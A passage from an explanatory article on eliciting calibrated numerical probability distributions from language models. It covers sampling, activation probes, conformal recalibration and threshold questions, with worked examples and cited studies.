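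Asking for an interval many times might work better. Epstein and colleagues propose that in each run, a model uses only a random slice of its distribution and treats that slice as the whole. If each slice contains half of the bicycle model's probability, an 80% interval contains only 40% of the full distribution. A run that uses the middle half, from 35 to 65, gives an interval from 38 to 62, and other runs give lower or higher intervals. If the theory is right, the 10% quantile of the lower ends and the 90% quantile of the upper ends across many runs will be the correct values of 20 and 80. The theory also explains why coverage stops rising, since no interval can contain more than its slice. But the theory is an assumption, and even if it holds, this method recovers the model's distribution without making it match the world.

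A questioner with access to the model's internal activations can avoid sampling. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) had Llama 2 7B continue series of numbers and drew 100 samples of the next number for each. They then trained a small network (a probe) to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the model's activations. On artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's samples. On real series from collections it had not seen, they contained 82%. For a probe trained only on artificial series, the figure on real series was 68%. These figures measure how closely the probe matches the model's samples, so if the samples are overconfident about the next number, an accurate probe will be too.

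Asking for the probability at several values of x is simpler, but models round their answers. Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, collected stated probabilities across 11 sets of yes-or-no problems. Claude 3 Sonnet used only 16 distinct values, a distilled Qwen model 21, and Amazon's Nova Pro 23. Most stated probabilities ended in 0 or 5. The Qwen model's token probabilities, by comparison, took 41,671 distinct values. Rounding distorts the tails most. If the bicycle model gives a 3% chance that ownership is at or below 6% and a 6% chance that it is at or below 12%, rounding to the nearest 5% makes both chances 5%.

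More detailed instructions increased the number of distinct probabilities Qwen gave from 28 to 179, but the chance that a randomly chosen positive case got a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one fell from 79% to 66%. The extra digits apparently added more noise than information. Some newer models round less. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found that multiples of 5% made up all of GPT-4o's stated probabilities on one task, but only 18% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

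### Widening the intervals afterwards

A questioner who has enough quantities with known values can correct overconfident intervals without changing the model. The method, *conformal recalibration*, measures how far past intervals missed and widens new ones accordingly. In Epstein and colleagues' version, an interval from L to U with true value y gets the score

s = max(L − y, y − U)

The score is positive if the truth lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. For n known quantities and a target coverage of 1 − α, the correction q is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score. The new interval runs from L − q to U + q.

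Suppose the questioner has nine past 80% intervals, with scores of −20, −12, −5, −1, 3, 6, 9, 14 and 25. Since 0.8 × 10 = 8, q is the eighth smallest score, 14, and the bicycle interval grows from 20–80 to 6–94. If the new quantity is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the widened interval contains the truth. This holds however bad the model's original intervals are.

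In FermiEval, recalibration brought coverage close to the target for all three models and cut the average Winkler score by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level. Recalibration also beat GPT-4o mini's token-probability intervals at every level. Hobor and colleagues used a version that multiplies each interval's width instead of adding a fixed amount, so the correction suits both percentages and salaries. Coverage rose close to 95% in most cases. However, they had at most 30 known answers for each combination of model, effort and topic. With 30 answers and a 95% target, the position is ⌈0.95 × 31⌉ = 30, so the worst miss determines how much every interval grows.

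The guarantee applies only to average coverage across all quantities. Suppose half of the quantities are easy to estimate and half are hard. Intervals that contain the true value 100% of the time for the easy half and 80% of the time for the hard half will meet a 90% target, but they are too wide for the easy half and too narrow for the hard half.

Recalibrating an interval also doesn't correct the curve's shape. If a model's health estimates are too low, the best correction would shift the whole curve toward higher values, but these methods extend both ends and leave the probabilities inside the interval unchanged. A questioner can adjust the whole curve by relabelling every quantile. For example, if 20% of past true values fell at or below the model's 10% quantile, that quantile is relabelled as the 20% quantile, and F(20) for bicycles rises from 0.10 to 0.20. This makes the whole curve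 calibrated on average, but applies the same correction to quantities the model knows well and quantities it doesn't.

A change in the model's settings can break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) applied conformal methods to multiple-choice questions to build sets of answers meant to include the correct one 70% of the time. Coverage was almost exactly 70% when the settings matched those used for calibration. When they differed, coverage fell short by an average of 15 to 22 percentage points across four small models. Anyone who recalibrates curves from threshold questions should therefore expect to recalibrate again after changing the model, its settings or the wording of the questions.

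### Would threshold questions reduce the overconfidence?

People often seem less overconfident when they judge a given range than when they produce one, and models may be similar. Michael and colleagues told models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the person's age at death. The models also gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers checked these probabilities against US life tables. Five reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave an average probability of 53.5%, compared with a true average of 54.2%. Six models without reasoning gave an average of 66.5%, compared with a true average of 52.8%.

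These averages hide errors in the shape of the distribution. Across all eleven models, the average stated chance of being within one year of the guess was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. For being within 20 years, the models gave 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. A curve built from those answers would have too much probability close to the guess and too much far from it. The reasoning models' answers followed the true chances much more closely, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others. But the models may have learned the life tables, which are widely published. The experiment also didn't collect intervals for the same questions, so it can't show that the format caused the better calibration.

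Recent models are also better calibrated about single answers than about intervals. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 for Claude Opus 4.5. In Hobor and colleagues' test, Opus 4.5's 95% intervals contained the true answer 52 percentage points less often than they should have. The two tests used different questions, so some of the contrast may be due to difficulty.

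The answer format can greatly affect how often a model is overconfident, even on the same set of questions. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number on a scale. A yes-or-no answer avoids the number scale, although a chance question still requires the model to compare its belief with a number. Threshold questions also avoid the ambiguity of "confidence interval", because they ask about the quantity itself.

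In the most direct comparison of formats for eliciting whole distributions, Renda and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for either the parameters of a distribution or five quantiles. The choice of format didn't meaningfully change accuracy or calibration. But both formats make the model produce values, so the comparison doesn't test threshold questions, which supply the value.

Threshold questions can't correct a belief distribution that is centred on the wrong value. If a model believes that 18% of people have a condition and the truth is 40%, answers that accurately reflect its belief will produce a curve centred around 18%. The answers may also be rounded, as stated probabilities are. A model that reasons to "about 5%" before answering will switch between yes and no at 5%, however finely the thresholds are spaced. Switch points that bunch at multiples of 5% would reveal this rounding.

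If Epstein and colleagues' slice theory is right, threshold questions will also produce distributions that are too narrow. Suppose again that each run uses a slice with half of the bicycle model's probability, and that the model answers value questions with a fresh draw from that slice. Values in the middle belong to more slices than values in the tails, so the share of yes answers to "Is it at or below 35?" will be 12.5% instead of 25%. At 20, it will be 2% instead of 10%. Chance questions have the same problem, because in half of all runs the slice lies entirely above 35 and the model gives "at or below 35" a 0% chance. The correction for stated intervals works because it uses the extreme answers across runs, and those are lost when the yes answers are averaged into a share.

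Better coverage wouldn't prove that threshold questions had fixed the problem, either, because anchoring could widen the curve and hide the overconfidence.

No published study appears to have built a distribution over a continuous quantity from a language model's yes-or-no answers alone and scored it against the truth. Plaud and colleagues come closest, but they score single events. Lee and colleagues ask about the same quantity in two ways, for example how many cities a civilization will have and whether it will have more than 25, but they score the yes-or-no answers as probability forecasts and don't build a distribution from them.

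A first test could use just one question per quantity, because Plaud and colleagues' scoring method also works with chance questions that use a random value and a random probability. Suppose the question is "Is the chance that ownership is at or below 35 above 40%?" and true ownership is 28%. The bicycle model answers no, because its F(35) is 0.25. Ownership was at or below 35, so the loss is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, and the estimated CRPS is 100 × 2 × 0.60 = 120. A yes would have scored zero. Single estimates are very noisy, but for a thousand quantities and calibrated curves shaped like the bicycle model's, the standard error would be about 1 point on an average score of 13. Scoring the same model's directly stated distributions on the same quantities would show which format gives distributions closer to the truth.
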